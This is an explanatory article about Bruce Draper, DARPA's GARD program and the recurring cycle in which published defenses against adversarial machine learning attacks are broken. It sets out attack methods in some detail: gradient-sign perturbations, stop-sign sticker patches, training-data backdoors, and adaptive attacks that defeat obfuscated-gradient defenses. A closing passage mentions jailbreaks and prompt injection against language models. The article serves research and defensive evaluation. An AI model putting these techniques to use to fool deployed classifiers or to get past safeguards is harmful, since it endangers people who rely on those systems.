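# Bruce Draper on the cycle of attacks and defenses in adversarial machine learning

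## Adversarial attacks and the DARPA program Draper ran

Bruce Draper is a professor of computer science at Colorado State University who works on computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that gets computers to interpret images. From 2019 to 2023 he was a program manager at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department agency that funds long-range research by outside teams. One of his programs, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), funded defenses for machine learning systems against people who deliberately try to fool them. By the time GARD began, work on such defenses had settled into a cycle in which one group would publish a defense and another would find a way around it. Draper commented on that cycle as GARD's manager, and his remarks concern a particular kind of attack.

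### How a small change fools a classifier

An image classifier takes an image, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns a label. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, often imperceptibly, to make the model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took photographs that the neural network AlexNet labelled correctly and computed a barely visible change for each. AlexNet then labelled every altered photograph shown in the paper as an ostrich.

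The case people usually cite is a panda. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, laid a faint pattern over a picture of one, and Google's image network GoogLeNet labelled the result a gibbon. In symbols, the attacker looks for a change d such that

f(x + d) ≠ y, with ‖d‖ ≤ e

where y is the correct label and ‖d‖ is the size of the change, measured by some chosen distance (a norm). The number e is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Goodfellow and colleagues used the max norm, which looks only at the pixel value that changes most, and set e to 0.007. That is roughly the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

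Finding d takes one calculation. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower a cost J, which measures how wrong the output is. The attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the pixels to raise J:

d = e · sign(∇ₓJ)

The gradient ∇ₓJ shows which direction to change each pixel to increase the error, and the attacker moves every pixel by e in that direction. Computing the gradient requires full access to the model and its weights, so this is a white-box attack.

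Goodfellow and colleagues explain why such small steps matter using a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. If there are n inputs, the weights have average size m, and the budget for changing each input is e, the attack shifts the sum by e·m·n. With 150,000 inputs, an average weight of 0.01 and a budget of 0.007, the shift is 10.5, although no single input has changed visibly. For the same budget, the shift grows with the number of pixels. They argue that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen to them.

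Random noise does far less harm than targeted changes because its effects mostly cancel out. Szegedy and colleagues added so much noise to pictures of handwritten digits that people could hardly read them, and a classifier still got 51% right. It got none right after targeted changes about one-sixteenth that size. They also found that adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different data. Between pairs of their digit classifiers, the error rate on transferred examples ranged from 2% to 87%. Even so, an attacker who cannot see a model's weights can build a substitute, attack that, and hope the result carries over.

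### Stickers and poisoned training data

Any claim about an attack or a defense depends on a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows, can change and wants to achieve. The panda attack requires an attacker who knows every weight and can edit the exact file the classifier receives. In an interview with Federal News Network, Draper treated this as an insider threat because the attacker needs access to the data stream. He also described physical attacks, in which someone alters the scene in front of the camera, for instance by putting a sticker on a stop sign, and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data so that the trained model misbehaves. He said academic projects before GARD had mostly studied the insider case and that GARD widened the work to the other two.

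Physical attacks are harder to carry out because a camera records the sign from changing distances and angles, may miss very faint patterns, and captures a background the attacker does not control. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) therefore computed one pattern to work across many photographs of a stop sign. They confined it to patches that look like graffiti and penalized colors that a printer cannot reproduce. When they put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, their classifier labeled it "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 test positions in the lab and in 84.8% of the frames they sampled from a phone mounted on a moving car.

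In that experiment, Eykholt and colleagues tested the attack on classifiers they had built themselves, not on a self-driving car. They gave the attack full access to the classifiers and cropped each image to the sign by hand. With a rougher automatic crop, the rate of "Speed Limit 45" readings fell to 70% on average. But DARPA's *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the statement that launched GARD, attributes the same kind of mistake to "ML used by a self-driving car", and Draper has told the story in much the same way.

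Later tests on real cars found the attacks less effective. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried published sticker attacks on four commercial car models without access to their software. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, substitute model and car, 28 had no effect, an overall success rate of 6.67% compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. A likely reason is that these cars remember a detected sign until they pass it, so an attack that hides the sign must work at every moment when the car could detect it. Yet the attacks succeeded every time against certain functions, so the threat is real. DARPA's *Sharpening AI Warfighting Advantage on the Battlefield* (2025) acknowledges that researchers have demonstrated attacks mostly in lab conditions, with full control over the data and access to the model.

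In a poisoning attack, the attacker acts before the model exists, so the formula for the panda does not apply. Someone might add a few hundred pictures to the training set, each showing a stop sign with a yellow square on it and labeled "speed limit". The trained model would read ordinary stop signs correctly but fail whenever the square appears, a weakness known as a backdoor. The attacker's budget is naturally measured in corrupted training examples, and a defense that limits pixel changes when the model is used offers no protection against poisoning.

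### Draper's route to the program

Draper worked on computer vision systems before he studied attacks on them. According to his *Research Background*, he wrote his 1993 doctoral thesis at the University of Massachusetts on using reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and reward, to control how a computer analyzes an image. He then spent three years working on unmanned ground vehicles, the forerunners of self-driving cars, with DARPA funding. From 1996 to 2019 he co-directed the computer vision lab at Colorado State, which worked on object tracking, gesture recognition and faces. By his account, the lab became a leader in the statistical evaluation of face recognition algorithms, which fits his later emphasis on testing.

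Draper made his name outside adversarial machine learning, and none of the 20 most cited papers listed in his CV is about adversarial attacks (Draper, 2025). The CV also lists GARD among the DARPA programs he inherited, not those he created. His comments on the field carry weight because he oversaw a large share of its funded research and had no defense method of his own to protect.

Hava Siegelmann, the program's first manager, presented it in DARPA's launch statement of February 6, 2019. "We must ensure ML is safe and incapable of being deceived," she said. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019), followed on February 12 with Siegelmann as technical contact. The planned start date was December 1, 2019, and the work was planned to last 48 months.

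Draper described the handover in *How to secure AI systems*, an Open Source Initiative podcast episode recorded in 2023. He said another manager had just set the project up and "had to leave DARPA unexpectedly", so he stepped in shortly before it started. He did not name the manager, but the dates suggest it was Siegelmann. GARD's design, including its goals and measures of success, was therefore in place before Draper arrived.

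The work seems to have started somewhat later than planned. In April 2020, Intel (2020) announced that it would lead one of the teams with the Georgia Institute of Technology in a four-year effort. DARPA (2021) identified Draper as GARD's program manager when it released the program's open-source testing tools in December 2021. He returned to Colorado State as department chair in 2023; DARPA limits program managers to five years. The program continued for a few months after his term ended. According to DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), the Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, and DARPA had by then transferred some of the tools to the Defense Department's central office for AI.

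### What GARD set out to do

The call for proposals, which describes an arms race between attacks and defenses, set three objectives:

1. a theoretical foundation that explains what makes a learning system vulnerable and what makes it robust;
2. general defenses, meaning defenses that hold against a broad category of attacks;
3. an evaluation framework that tests defenses in realistic scenarios, each with its own threat model.

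DARPA excluded "research solely focused on developing defenses to specific attacks", methods that only detect an attack, and work on robustness to ordinary random noise. It left out noise because, as the mathematics above shows, an attacker can reliably produce an input that would almost never occur by chance. To keep the testing independent, DARPA barred any organization it selected to develop theory or defenses from also building the testbed.

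The program was to get harder over three phases of 12, 18 and 18 months. Phase 1 dealt with a single sensor, such as one camera or one microphone. Phase 2 added several sensors at once, backdoors, and black-box attacks, in which the attacker can only send inputs and watch the outputs. Phase 3 combined different kinds of sensor, such as video with sound, and added white-box attacks. Every phase was to include at least one test in the physical world. Every team had to defend still images and its choice of sound, video or both.

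### Two measures of success

DARPA scored defenses with two ratios built from four accuracies, each the share of inputs a model classifies correctly:

- N, with no attack;
- P, under attack with no defense;
- B, under attack with an existing baseline defense;
- M, under attack with the new defense.

The Defense Figure of Merit, DFOM = (M − P)/(N − P), is the fraction of the lost accuracy that the new defense recovers. The Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense, DIBD = (M − P)/(B − P), is the ratio of the new defense's gain to the baseline defense's gain. The announcement suggests adversarial training as the baseline. In adversarial training, developers train the model on the worst altered inputs they can find.

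Take a classifier that is right 90% of the time when nobody interferes and 10% of the time under attack. The baseline brings it back to 50% and a new defense to 70%. Then

DFOM = (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.60/0.80 = 0.75

DIBD = (0.70 − 0.10)/(0.50 − 0.10) = 0.60/0.40 = 1.5

The new defense recovers three-quarters of the loss and does one and a half times as well as the baseline. The program's targets were to exceed the following values.

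| Phase | Images (DFOM / DIBD) | Sound and video (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 / 1.3 | 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | 0.7 / 2 | 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | 0.95 / 3 | 0.95 / 100 |

For images, the defense in the example passes Phase 1. In Phase 2 it meets the first target but misses the second, as even a perfect defense would. A perfect defense would restore accuracy to 90%, giving a DFOM of 1 and a DIBD of 0.80/0.40 = 2, but the target requires a DIBD above 2.

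The baseline limits how high DIBD can go. Dividing one ratio by the other gives DIBD = DFOM/b, where b is the share of lost accuracy that the baseline recovers, (B − P)/(N − P), or 0.5 in the example. DFOM cannot exceed 1 unless the defended model under attack beats the original model without an attack, so with that exception DIBD cannot exceed 1/b. A DIBD of 3 requires a baseline that recovers at most a third of the loss, which in the example is an accuracy of at most about 37%. The final target for sound and video, 100, requires a baseline that recovers at most 1%. These targets make sense as a guess that existing defenses would do very badly in the later scenarios, but they are poor measures of progress because a better baseline makes them impossible to reach.

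The rule for passing is also unclear. The announcement calls for the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of results over random samples of inputs. Read literally, this would let a defense pass by reaching the target in one sample out of ten, though the drafters more likely meant nine out of ten. Neither ratio, DFOM or DIBD, directly penalizes a defense for making a model perform worse on clean images. DARPA listed further measures to be read alongside the ratios, including computing time, energy use and the errors a defense introduces.

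Both ratios measure recovered accuracy only under the attacks that the evaluators ran, which GARD drew from the published literature. If a new attack the next month cut the new defense's accuracy from 70% to 15%, with P still at 10%, its DFOM would drop from 0.75 to about 0.06, even though the defense itself had not changed. "We're always worried about the unknown attack," Draper told Federal News Network, "the attack we haven't thought of yet." He looked to the program's theoretical work to address that problem.

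## What Draper argued, and what is only credited to him

Draper himself expressed worry about unknown attacks. Other views attributed to him, including the GARD program's sharpest criticism of existing defenses, come from text DARPA wrote before he took over the program.

### DARPA's diagnosis

DARPA's 2019 call for proposals contains the bleakest account of the cycle. The agency wrote that the acceleration in machine learning attack capabilities "has promoted an arms race," in which researchers develop a defense against a new attack and others then devise an attack that gets around it. It described the field as "increasingly pessimistic" because effective defenses looked much harder to build than new attacks, and added that recent theory suggested attacks on deep neural networks might be inevitable. Siegelmann ran GARD at the time, so Draper probably did not help write the call.

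DARPA made a similar complaint in its launch statement the same month, writing that existing defenses dealt with "specific, pre-defined adversarial attacks" and failed against others. Siegelmann compared the broad defense she wanted to the immune system, which remembers an attack and responds better to the next one.

Three years later, Hunter (2022) attributed the same complaint to Draper. *DARPA Releases GARD Program to Help Strengthen AI Against Attacks*, a post for the Computing Community Consortium, quotes him as saying that defenses "tend to be highly specific and are effective only against particular attacks." That sentence is identical to one in the 2019 announcement except for a comma. The rest of the quotation also follows the announcement closely, but it softens a criticism of existing tests by changing measures that "are less relevant to security" to measures that "may not be relevant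 to security".

The softened version also appears, unsigned, on DARPA's program page, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception*. Nearly the same text appears in *GARD* (2022), a page from the Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, that lists Draper only as project lead. Hunter most likely took the passage from program text and attributed it to Draper. Something similar seems to have happened with another DARPA manager, Alvaro Velasquez, after Draper left. ClearanceJobs' *DARPA Deploys Cutting Edge Technology to Shield Military AI* (2024) credited GARD's aims to him in words very close to the program text, apparently with "ML" wrongly expanded to "military learning".

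The passage is poor evidence of how Draper himself thought about the cycle, although he was running the program when Hunter quoted it and may well have agreed with it.

### Draper's own statements

His own remarks on GARD date from about 2021 to 2023. DARPA's press release of December 21, 2021 quotes him several times. In an interview for Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks*, published on January 7, 2022, he called the techniques for defending trained models "brand new". The Federal News Network interview is undated, but Draper said in it that GARD had started about two years earlier and had about two years left, which suggests early 2022.

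ZDNET published its article in February 2023 or later, since it discusses Microsoft's Bing Chat. Some of the interviews may be older, because David Slater of Two Six Technologies, a GARD contractor, said the program would end "in two years", and GARD was due to end in 2024. The Open Source Initiative released its podcast, the fullest record of Draper's views, on February 9, 2023.

Draper is not known to have called the cycle unsustainable. In these interviews he describes it as a game of cat and mouse and does not use the phrase "arms race." He also appeared in *The AI tutor* (2021), an episode of DARPA's podcast. DARPA published a summary of the episode but no transcript, and the summary mentions attacks on AI only briefly and does not discuss the cycle.

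### The argument and its premises

Draper never laid out his argument in order, but it can be pieced together from the interviews. Defenses are built for known attacks, but the dangerous attack may be one nobody has thought of. AI is moving into uses where a failure can kill people. Computer security shows what happens when defenders start late. The field therefore needs theory, defenses that cover more than one attack, and honest testing.

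The complaint that defenses fit particular attacks was broadly right in 2019 but too sweeping. DARPA itself made an exception for adversarial training, which is meant to withstand any attack method that stays within the perturbation budget. But the budget is measured in one norm, so the protection may not extend to changes that are small by some other measure. Suppose a developer trains a model to withstand changes of up to 0.007 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If a black sticker on a sign takes a pixel from 0.8 to 0.1, that pixel changes by 0.7, a hundred times the budget, even if the sticker covers only a small part of the sign. The model could resist every attack the developer planned for and still misread the sign. Unknown attacks therefore often break the threat model's assumptions.

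A research program has trouble testing defenses against unknown attacks. DARPA required GARD's defenses to face attacks published during the program as well as older ones, but it barred the teams from developing new attacks to advance their own research. A defense would therefore be tested against a new kind of attack only after somebody had published it. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher who worked on GARD, told ZDNET that even when a team does everything as well as it can, a later attack can still prove its paper wrong.

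When discussing safety-critical uses, Draper usually contrasted film recommendations with cars. He told the Open Source Initiative that sabotaging Netflix's suggestions causes inconvenience, which he thought helped explain why Silicon Valley had done so little work on defenses. He then imagined an adversary causing crashes throughout a city full of self-driving cars and bringing traffic to a halt.

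That scenario needs a more powerful attack than a sticker, which affects only the cars that pass it. In tests by Wang and colleagues, most published sticker attacks had no effect on commercial cars. To stop a city, an attacker would need a weakness shared by a large fleet, such as a backdoor in a model that thousands of cars use. Slater told ZDNET that poisoning a model multiplies the damage if many others go on to use it. Draper's worst case is therefore a better reason to study poisoning than to study stickers on stop signs, the example he gave more often.

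Draper argued that people had connected the world's computers before thinking about malicious users. He said on the podcast that those defending the computers were now "constantly playing catch up", and he wanted AI's defenders to start work before the attackers did. This is a good argument for starting early, but it offers less support for the hope of a general defense because, as Draper acknowledged, computer security has never found one.

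Draper told Federal News Network that an adversarial attack needs no network connection because it works through the system's ordinary inputs. Taking a machine offline therefore does not protect it from such an attack. A programmer can often fix a software flaw by changing a few lines of code, but a model's weakness can be harder to repair because it may be spread across millions of weights.

Draper acknowledged that real attacks were still rare. He told Federal News Network that MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government, kept a public list of known cases, but that there were not many and most amounted to "mischief, rather than anything life-threatening". He told ZDNET that ordinary cyberattacks were still easier for a bad actor. The most serious case he described was from 2017. He said on the podcast that malware makers had worked out how to fool a company's AI-based malware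 detector and then attacked its customers. He gave no source for the story.

A public list is bound to miss some attacks. "When the attackers do well, you don't know you're being attacked," Draper said. In a 2025 opinion piece for The Cipher Brief, *Counter-AI May Be the Most Important AI Battlefront*, a former CIA official wrote that hostile operations against AI were often moving faster than US defenses could adapt. That is an insider's impression and doesn't show how many attacks there are. Also in 2025, Nathaniel Bastian, who manages a later DARPA program on attacks against military AI, said the agency had not fully explored how an adversary could combine known weaknesses to do real harm on the battlefield.

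The case for GARD therefore depended on a forecast that attacks would increase as AI became more valuable. Preparing early makes sense if the defenses last, but if each one fails within a year or so, much of the early work will protect nobody by the time serious attackers arrive.

The need for honest testing depends less on that forecast. Draper said on the podcast that robustness usually reduces accuracy somewhat, and that nobody can make sensible policy without knowing how much accuracy a defense loses and how much protection it adds. He thought insurers would want the same figures, since they might have to pay when a vulnerable car crashed. A buyer needs those measurements whether attacks are common or rare, and this is the strongest part of his argument.

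### Ending the cycle or managing it

Some of Draper's remarks suggest that he hoped to end the cycle. He told Federal News Network that he wanted a theory that "defends against all possible effects" ("effects" may be a mistranscription of "attacks"). He also wanted defenses that no sticker, spatter of paint or "small clever change" could defeat. Taken literally, these goals would leave attackers with no weaknesses to find.

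Draper expected attackers to keep finding ways around defenses. "It'll be a perpetual game of cat and mouse," he told ZDNET. On the podcast, he doubted that anyone could come up with "one defense that will be perfect forever" and said cybersecurity had never had one.

The interviews give little sign that Draper lowered his hopes between 2022 and 2023. In the Federal News Network interview, where he sounded most ambitious, he already said the threat would outlast GARD and that he wanted a community to go on developing defenses. A year later, on the podcast, he was still asking for a deeper theory. He seems to have believed throughout that theory would show how far a defense could be trusted and that people would keep replacing defenses as attacks improved. On balance, the record suggests that he argued for managing the cycle, though whether a theory could cover every attack is a separate question.

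Draper described managing the cycle through a common toolkit that developers would use to build their systems. When someone published a new attack, a community of researchers would look for a defense and release it through the toolkit. Because all the systems would use the same interfaces, each developer could add the new defense quickly, much as computer users install security updates.

One weakness in the comparison with updates is that adversarial training changes the model itself, so updating the defense requires retraining, and DARPA had called the method slow in 2019. Systems already in use would stay exposed in the meantime. A defense rushed out against the latest attack could also work only against that attack, which was DARPA's original complaint.

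### The comparison with cryptography

Draper took cryptography as a model. In the December 2021 release he praised its openness and said that technology improves when people can "take a run at things". Cryptographers normally publish an encryption method and keep only the key secret, so anyone can try to break it, and people come to trust a method that survives those attempts. Cryptography thus has its own cycle of proposals and breaks, but much of it happens before people rely on a method. GARD's shared tests were a way to make some of that scrutiny happen earlier in machine learning.

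On the podcast he turned to measurement. Encryption specialists can point to the length of a key to show how much security they have, he said, and "we don't have that equivalent yet." A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values. An attacker who tries them one at a time will on average need about half that many guesses:

2ᵏ / 2 = 2ᵏ⁻¹

Finding a 128-bit key by brute force takes about 1.7 × 10³⁸ guesses on average. At a trillion guesses a second, the search would take about 5 × 10¹⁸ years. Each extra bit doubles the number of guesses.

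The figure holds only if the attacker has no shortcut. If someone found a flaw that made a 128-bit key only as strong as a 64-bit one, the same machine would need about 9.2 × 10¹⁸ guesses, which would take 107 days. People are confident that no such flaw exists largely because skilled attackers have tried for years and failed, so the figure's usefulness depends on the open testing that Draper also admired.

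Machine learning's numbers measure different things. The perturbation budget doesn't measure how much work an attack takes; against an undefended network, the method of Goodfellow and colleagues needs only one gradient calculation. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a model still gets right under attack, and it holds only for the attack used in the test. Even 70% would be poor by the standards of cryptography, where a method that exposed 30% of messages would be useless.

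Cryptographers can also define exactly what it means to break a code. Draper wanted classifiers that "no minor change" could fool, but whether a change is minor depends on whether a person would still see a stop sign. Any equivalent of key length for classifiers would first need a precise definition of the changes it covers.

### The tools and what became of them

The practical side of Draper's plan was a set of free tools for two groups. The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM had created before GARD, was for developers. They can use this software library to try standard attacks on their own models and add known defenses. ART covers altered inputs, poisoned training data, and attempts to copy a model or extract information about its training data.

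Two Six Technologies built Armory for people who test a system before an organization relies on it. A tester writes a file that specifies the test, and Armory runs it in a self-contained software environment so that others can repeat it. Testers can swap attacks and defenses, many of them from ART. Draper wanted testing tools partly because the military buys much of its AI from companies. "How do you know if it's safe?" he asked in the Air & Space Forces Magazine interview. Armory could test a system only against known attacks, so a good result did not address his main worry.

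The third resource, APRICOT (Adversarial Patches Rearranged In COnText), was a dataset for testing physical attacks on systems that locate objects in images. DARPA also released training material from Google.

Draper told the Open Source Initiative that he hoped an international community would keep the work going after DARPA's funding ended in 2024. He expected universities to supply most of the new defenses and companies to do most of the testing, with IBM and Two Six as organizers.

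The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) took up both main tools, ART and Armory. Its February slides, *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), list them as testing software. The following month Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office that ran GARD, said at a think-tank event that the program had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against noise patterns and physical attacks, according to CSIS's transcript, *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD* (2024). He gave no figures there to show how well the defenses worked.

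The handover led to new versions of both tools. CDAO's Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) program develops software for testing AI across the Defense Department. The software company Kitware, in *CDAO JATIC*, describes the department's existing testing as fragmented, with separate programs building tools that may not work together. According to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*, IBM made a version of ART for JATIC for military uses such as drones and surveillance. Two Six Technologies rebuilt Armory as a simpler library with money from DARPA and JATIC, according to the company's project page, *Armory-library*.

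The company then retired the original Armory. Ecosyste.ms' *armory-testbed*, an automated record of the old project, showed in June 2026 that nobody had updated the code for more than two years. This is expected after a replacement and gives little evidence of how many people use the new library. APRICOT, a fixed dataset, has no comparable public record of later development.

ART is more active. pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counted 1.9 million downloads by June 2026, including 27,716 in the previous 30 days. Those figures include automated downloads, so the number of users is smaller. The latest version was then eleven months old, although Good First Issue's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* recorded a code change in December 2025.

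Draper had hoped that new defenses would spread quickly through ART. NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*, the notes for a 2025 version, lists no new defense. The main additions were support for newer object-detection models and a new score for measuring robustness. One release proves little about the whole project, but downloads alone do not show that the rapid exchange he described is happening.

ART has also had a conventional security flaw. Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*, an entry in a public register of software flaws, describes it in versions up to 1.20.1. The flaw is in one component, used in automated testing pipelines, which opens saved model files without restricting what they may contain. An attacker who supplies a doctored file can run commands on the tester's computer, and people who test untrusted models are especially likely to open such files.

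In March 2025, a year after the handover to CDAO, Bastian said there was no well-developed way to find vulnerabilities in AI-enabled battlefield systems already in service. DARPA reported his statement when it announced his program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). DARPA planned to spend 24 months building a team that would attack military ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises and adopt new techniques as they appeared.

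## Why published defenses kept breaking

Carlini had been breaking defenses for years before he worked on GARD. In three studies published between 2017 and 2020, he and several co-authors attacked batches of recent defenses one by one. Most were far weaker than their inventors had reported, which Carlini and his co-authors attributed mainly to how the inventors had tested them.

### Ten detectors

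By 2017 some researchers had given up on classifying adversarial examples correctly and were trying to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tried to evade ten detection methods from seven papers. They varied what the attacker knew about the detector, from nothing to every detail.

Six of the ten defenses were much less effective than people believed, even when the attacker knew nothing about them. Against a fully informed attacker, five of the ten added no protection, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

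In one case, developers retrained a digit classifier with an extra category for adversarial examples. The retrained classifier flagged 98.5% of adversarial examples made by an attacker who didn't know about the defense. When Carlini and Wagner attacked it directly, they succeeded every time, using changes to the images that were only about 10% larger on average than those needed to fool an unprotected network.

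Some developers had also tested their defenses on images that were too easy. A method that checked whether an image resembled the training data nearly doubled the change an attacker needed on handwritten digits, but it made no difference on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs. The best of the ten methods ran the network many times with random parts switched off and rejected images on which the answers varied. On CIFAR-10 it forced the attacker to make changes about five times as large, but people still could not see them. For seven of the ten methods, the developers had not released their code, even when asked, so Carlini and Wagner had to rebuild those methods before testing them.

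### Obfuscated gradients

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) looked for a common cause of these failures. They examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, choosing those whose inventors claimed resistance to white-box attacks but offered no proof. Seven relied on what Athalye and colleagues called obfuscated gradients. They broke six of the seven completely and one partly, always within the threat model the inventors had chosen.

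A white-box attacker uses the gradient to decide which way to change each pixel. A defense with obfuscated gradients makes the gradient useless without removing the changes that fool the classifier. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel down to the nearest tenth before the classifier receives it. Moving a pixel from 0.250 to 0.251 then changes nothing, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, d = e · sign(∇ₓJ), gives d = 0, and the attack leaves the image as it was. A developer who ran only that test would report that the attack had not reduced the model's accuracy.

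The model is as weak as before. With a budget of 0.007, an attacker can move a pixel from 0.295 to 0.302, and the rounding turns that into a jump from 0.2 to 0.3. If pixel values are spread evenly, about 7% of pixels are close enough to a step to cross it in the direction the attacker wants. In the simple additive model from earlier, with 150,000 inputs and an average weight of 0.01, that makes 10,500 pixels, each shifting by 0.1:

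10,500 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10.5

This is the same shift as without the rounding. The attacker only has to find the right direction some other way.

One of the ICLR defenses, thermometer encoding, resembled this example. It replaced each pixel value with a row of on-off values. Its inventors combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues cut to 30%. Adversarial training alone kept 47%, so the extra defense made the model weaker. The inventors had trained the model against an attack that the encoding hampered, and it had not learned to resist a better one.

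Other defenses hid the gradient by adding randomness, so that it changed direction on each run, or by processing the image so many times that the gradient became too small or too large to use. One randomized defense kept 32.8% accuracy under the strongest attack its inventors tried, and they dismissed a stronger one as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy to zero.

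They also listed signs that a test has gone wrong. A test is suspect if attackers who cannot see the model do better than those who can, or if letting attackers change the picture more does not help them. An attack with no limit on those changes should always succeed, since the attacker could replace the whole picture. The two defenses that did not obfuscate gradients, adversarial training and a variant of it, performed about as well as claimed.

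### When defenders did test adaptively

Athalye and colleagues wanted every new defense to face an adaptive attack, which somebody designs after the defense is complete, using full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. Their reasoning follows from what robust accuracy measures. The figure that matters is the lowest accuracy that any permitted attack can cause, but a tester can find only the lowest among the attacks tried:

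true robust accuracy ≤ measured robust accuracy

Testing a defense against an additional attack can lower its measured accuracy but never raise it. For example, one attack might fool a model on the first four of ten images, and another on the next four. Each attack alone leaves 60% accuracy, but an attacker who can choose between them for each image leaves only 20%.

Researchers took the advice, and the share of new defenses tested adaptively by their inventors rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Aleksander Madry of MIT, who had developed the standard form of adversarial training, was a co-author. The team chose thirteen defenses from three leading conferences and got around every one, although nearly all had been tested adaptively.

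Some of the thirteen defenses remained partly effective. Tramèr and colleagues had expected one of them, a set of detectors built with adversarial training, to survive because its inventors "seemed to have done everything right". The attacks cut its accuracy from 30% to 11% in one version and from 55% to 37% in another. Another defense's accuracy fell to zero on CIFAR-10. Twelve of the thirteen teams replied when contacted, and all twelve accepted the results.

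The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the inventors had tried, and they used only well-known techniques. Inventors often made the mistake of reusing an attack that had beaten an earlier defense without redesigning it for the new one. The results show that an inventor's own adaptive test is weak evidence that a defense works. Inventors know their defense better than anyone, but they may lose a publication if they break it. Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defenses to illustrate different ideas, so the results do not give a failure rate for the whole field.

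### Narrow defenses or weak tests

DARPA complained that defenses were too specific to particular attacks, a criticism later credited to Draper. This was true of several 2017 detectors, which caught the weak attacks their developers had used but missed stronger ones. Thermometer encoding, however, was not designed against any one attack. It was meant to break up the near-linear behavior that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples in general, yet on its own it gave no measurable protection. Since a defense with a general aim can also fail, only a good test will show whether it works.

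Draper also worried about attacks nobody had thought of. Carlini and his co-authors mostly found weaknesses that the defenses' inventors could have found themselves, within their own threat models and, by 2020, with familiar tools. Many of the failures were therefore easier to prevent than Draper's account suggests. But these studies could not show whether he was right to worry about attacks that break the threat model's assumptions, because Carlini and his co-authors deliberately kept to those assumptions.

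The two diagnoses lead to different remedies. Draper wanted theory and broader defenses, while Carlini and his co-authors wanted inventors to try much harder to break their own defenses. Better testing has to come first, because without it nobody could tell whether a program that funded general defenses had produced one. Draper wanted better testing too, and he had Carlini working on it.

### Carlini's part in GARD

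Carlini's job in GARD was to advise the teams on their research and keep them up to date, so that they did not build something already obsolete. In 2020 he and Alexey Kurakin had written a self-study course in evaluating defenses, which Google released and DARPA included in the tools it published in December 2021. The course contains simplified versions of common defenses known to be broken, which DARPA called "test dummies". Students try to break each one and can then study how it fails. Draper said the purpose was to help researchers see "how their ideas really work".

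Carlini told ZDNET that people who practiced on known failures might learn to break their own inventions and then produce something more likely to be correct. He did not think effort alone was enough, since a researcher can "simultaneously try as hard as possible to be correct and to be wrong".

GARD's rule against its defense teams developing new attacks fit awkwardly with that lesson. DARPA planned to set a list of published attacks at the start and revise it before each evaluation. The team running the testbed would add newly published attacks and adapt them to the scenario, for example by turning a digital attack into a physical one, whereas an adaptive attack is adapted to the defense.

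The rule's effect depended on what counted as a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses with existing techniques, so a lenient reading would have let GARD's teams attack their own defenses the same way. Carlini's course suggests that DARPA wanted them to. DARPA also helped fund the 2020 study, although the acknowledgments do not name GARD. A strict reading would have limited the teams to running other people's attacks unchanged, a mistake that Tramèr and colleagues had often found.

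Testing a defense against published attacks can show that it is broken, but a defense that passes may have passed only because of the attacks chosen. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that for any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it. They recommended using earlier attacks only as a sanity check.

Thermometer encoding shows how far GARD's scores could have been off. An undefended network got 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images right and practically none under attack, so N = 0.95 and P = 0. If the baseline is adversarial training at 47%, the inventors' own test gives

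DFOM = 0.80/0.95 = 0.84 and DIBD = 0.80/0.47 = 1.70

which easily passes Phase 1. With the adaptive result of 30%, DFOM falls to 0.32 and DIBD to 0.64, meaning that the defense is worse than the baseline. DARPA knew that weak attacks could flatter a defense, and warned of it when explaining one of its minor measures.

Testing a system against published attacks is still useful to buyers, because most real attackers are likely to copy a known method. But it does not show how the system would fare against a determined adversary, which is the kind the Defense Department has to plan for.

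### The same mistakes with language models

Research has since moved from image classifiers to language models. Developers worry about jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to produce something they trained it to refuse. They also worry about prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material the model reads for the user, such as a web page or an email. Developers have often tested defenses on fixed lists of old attack prompts.

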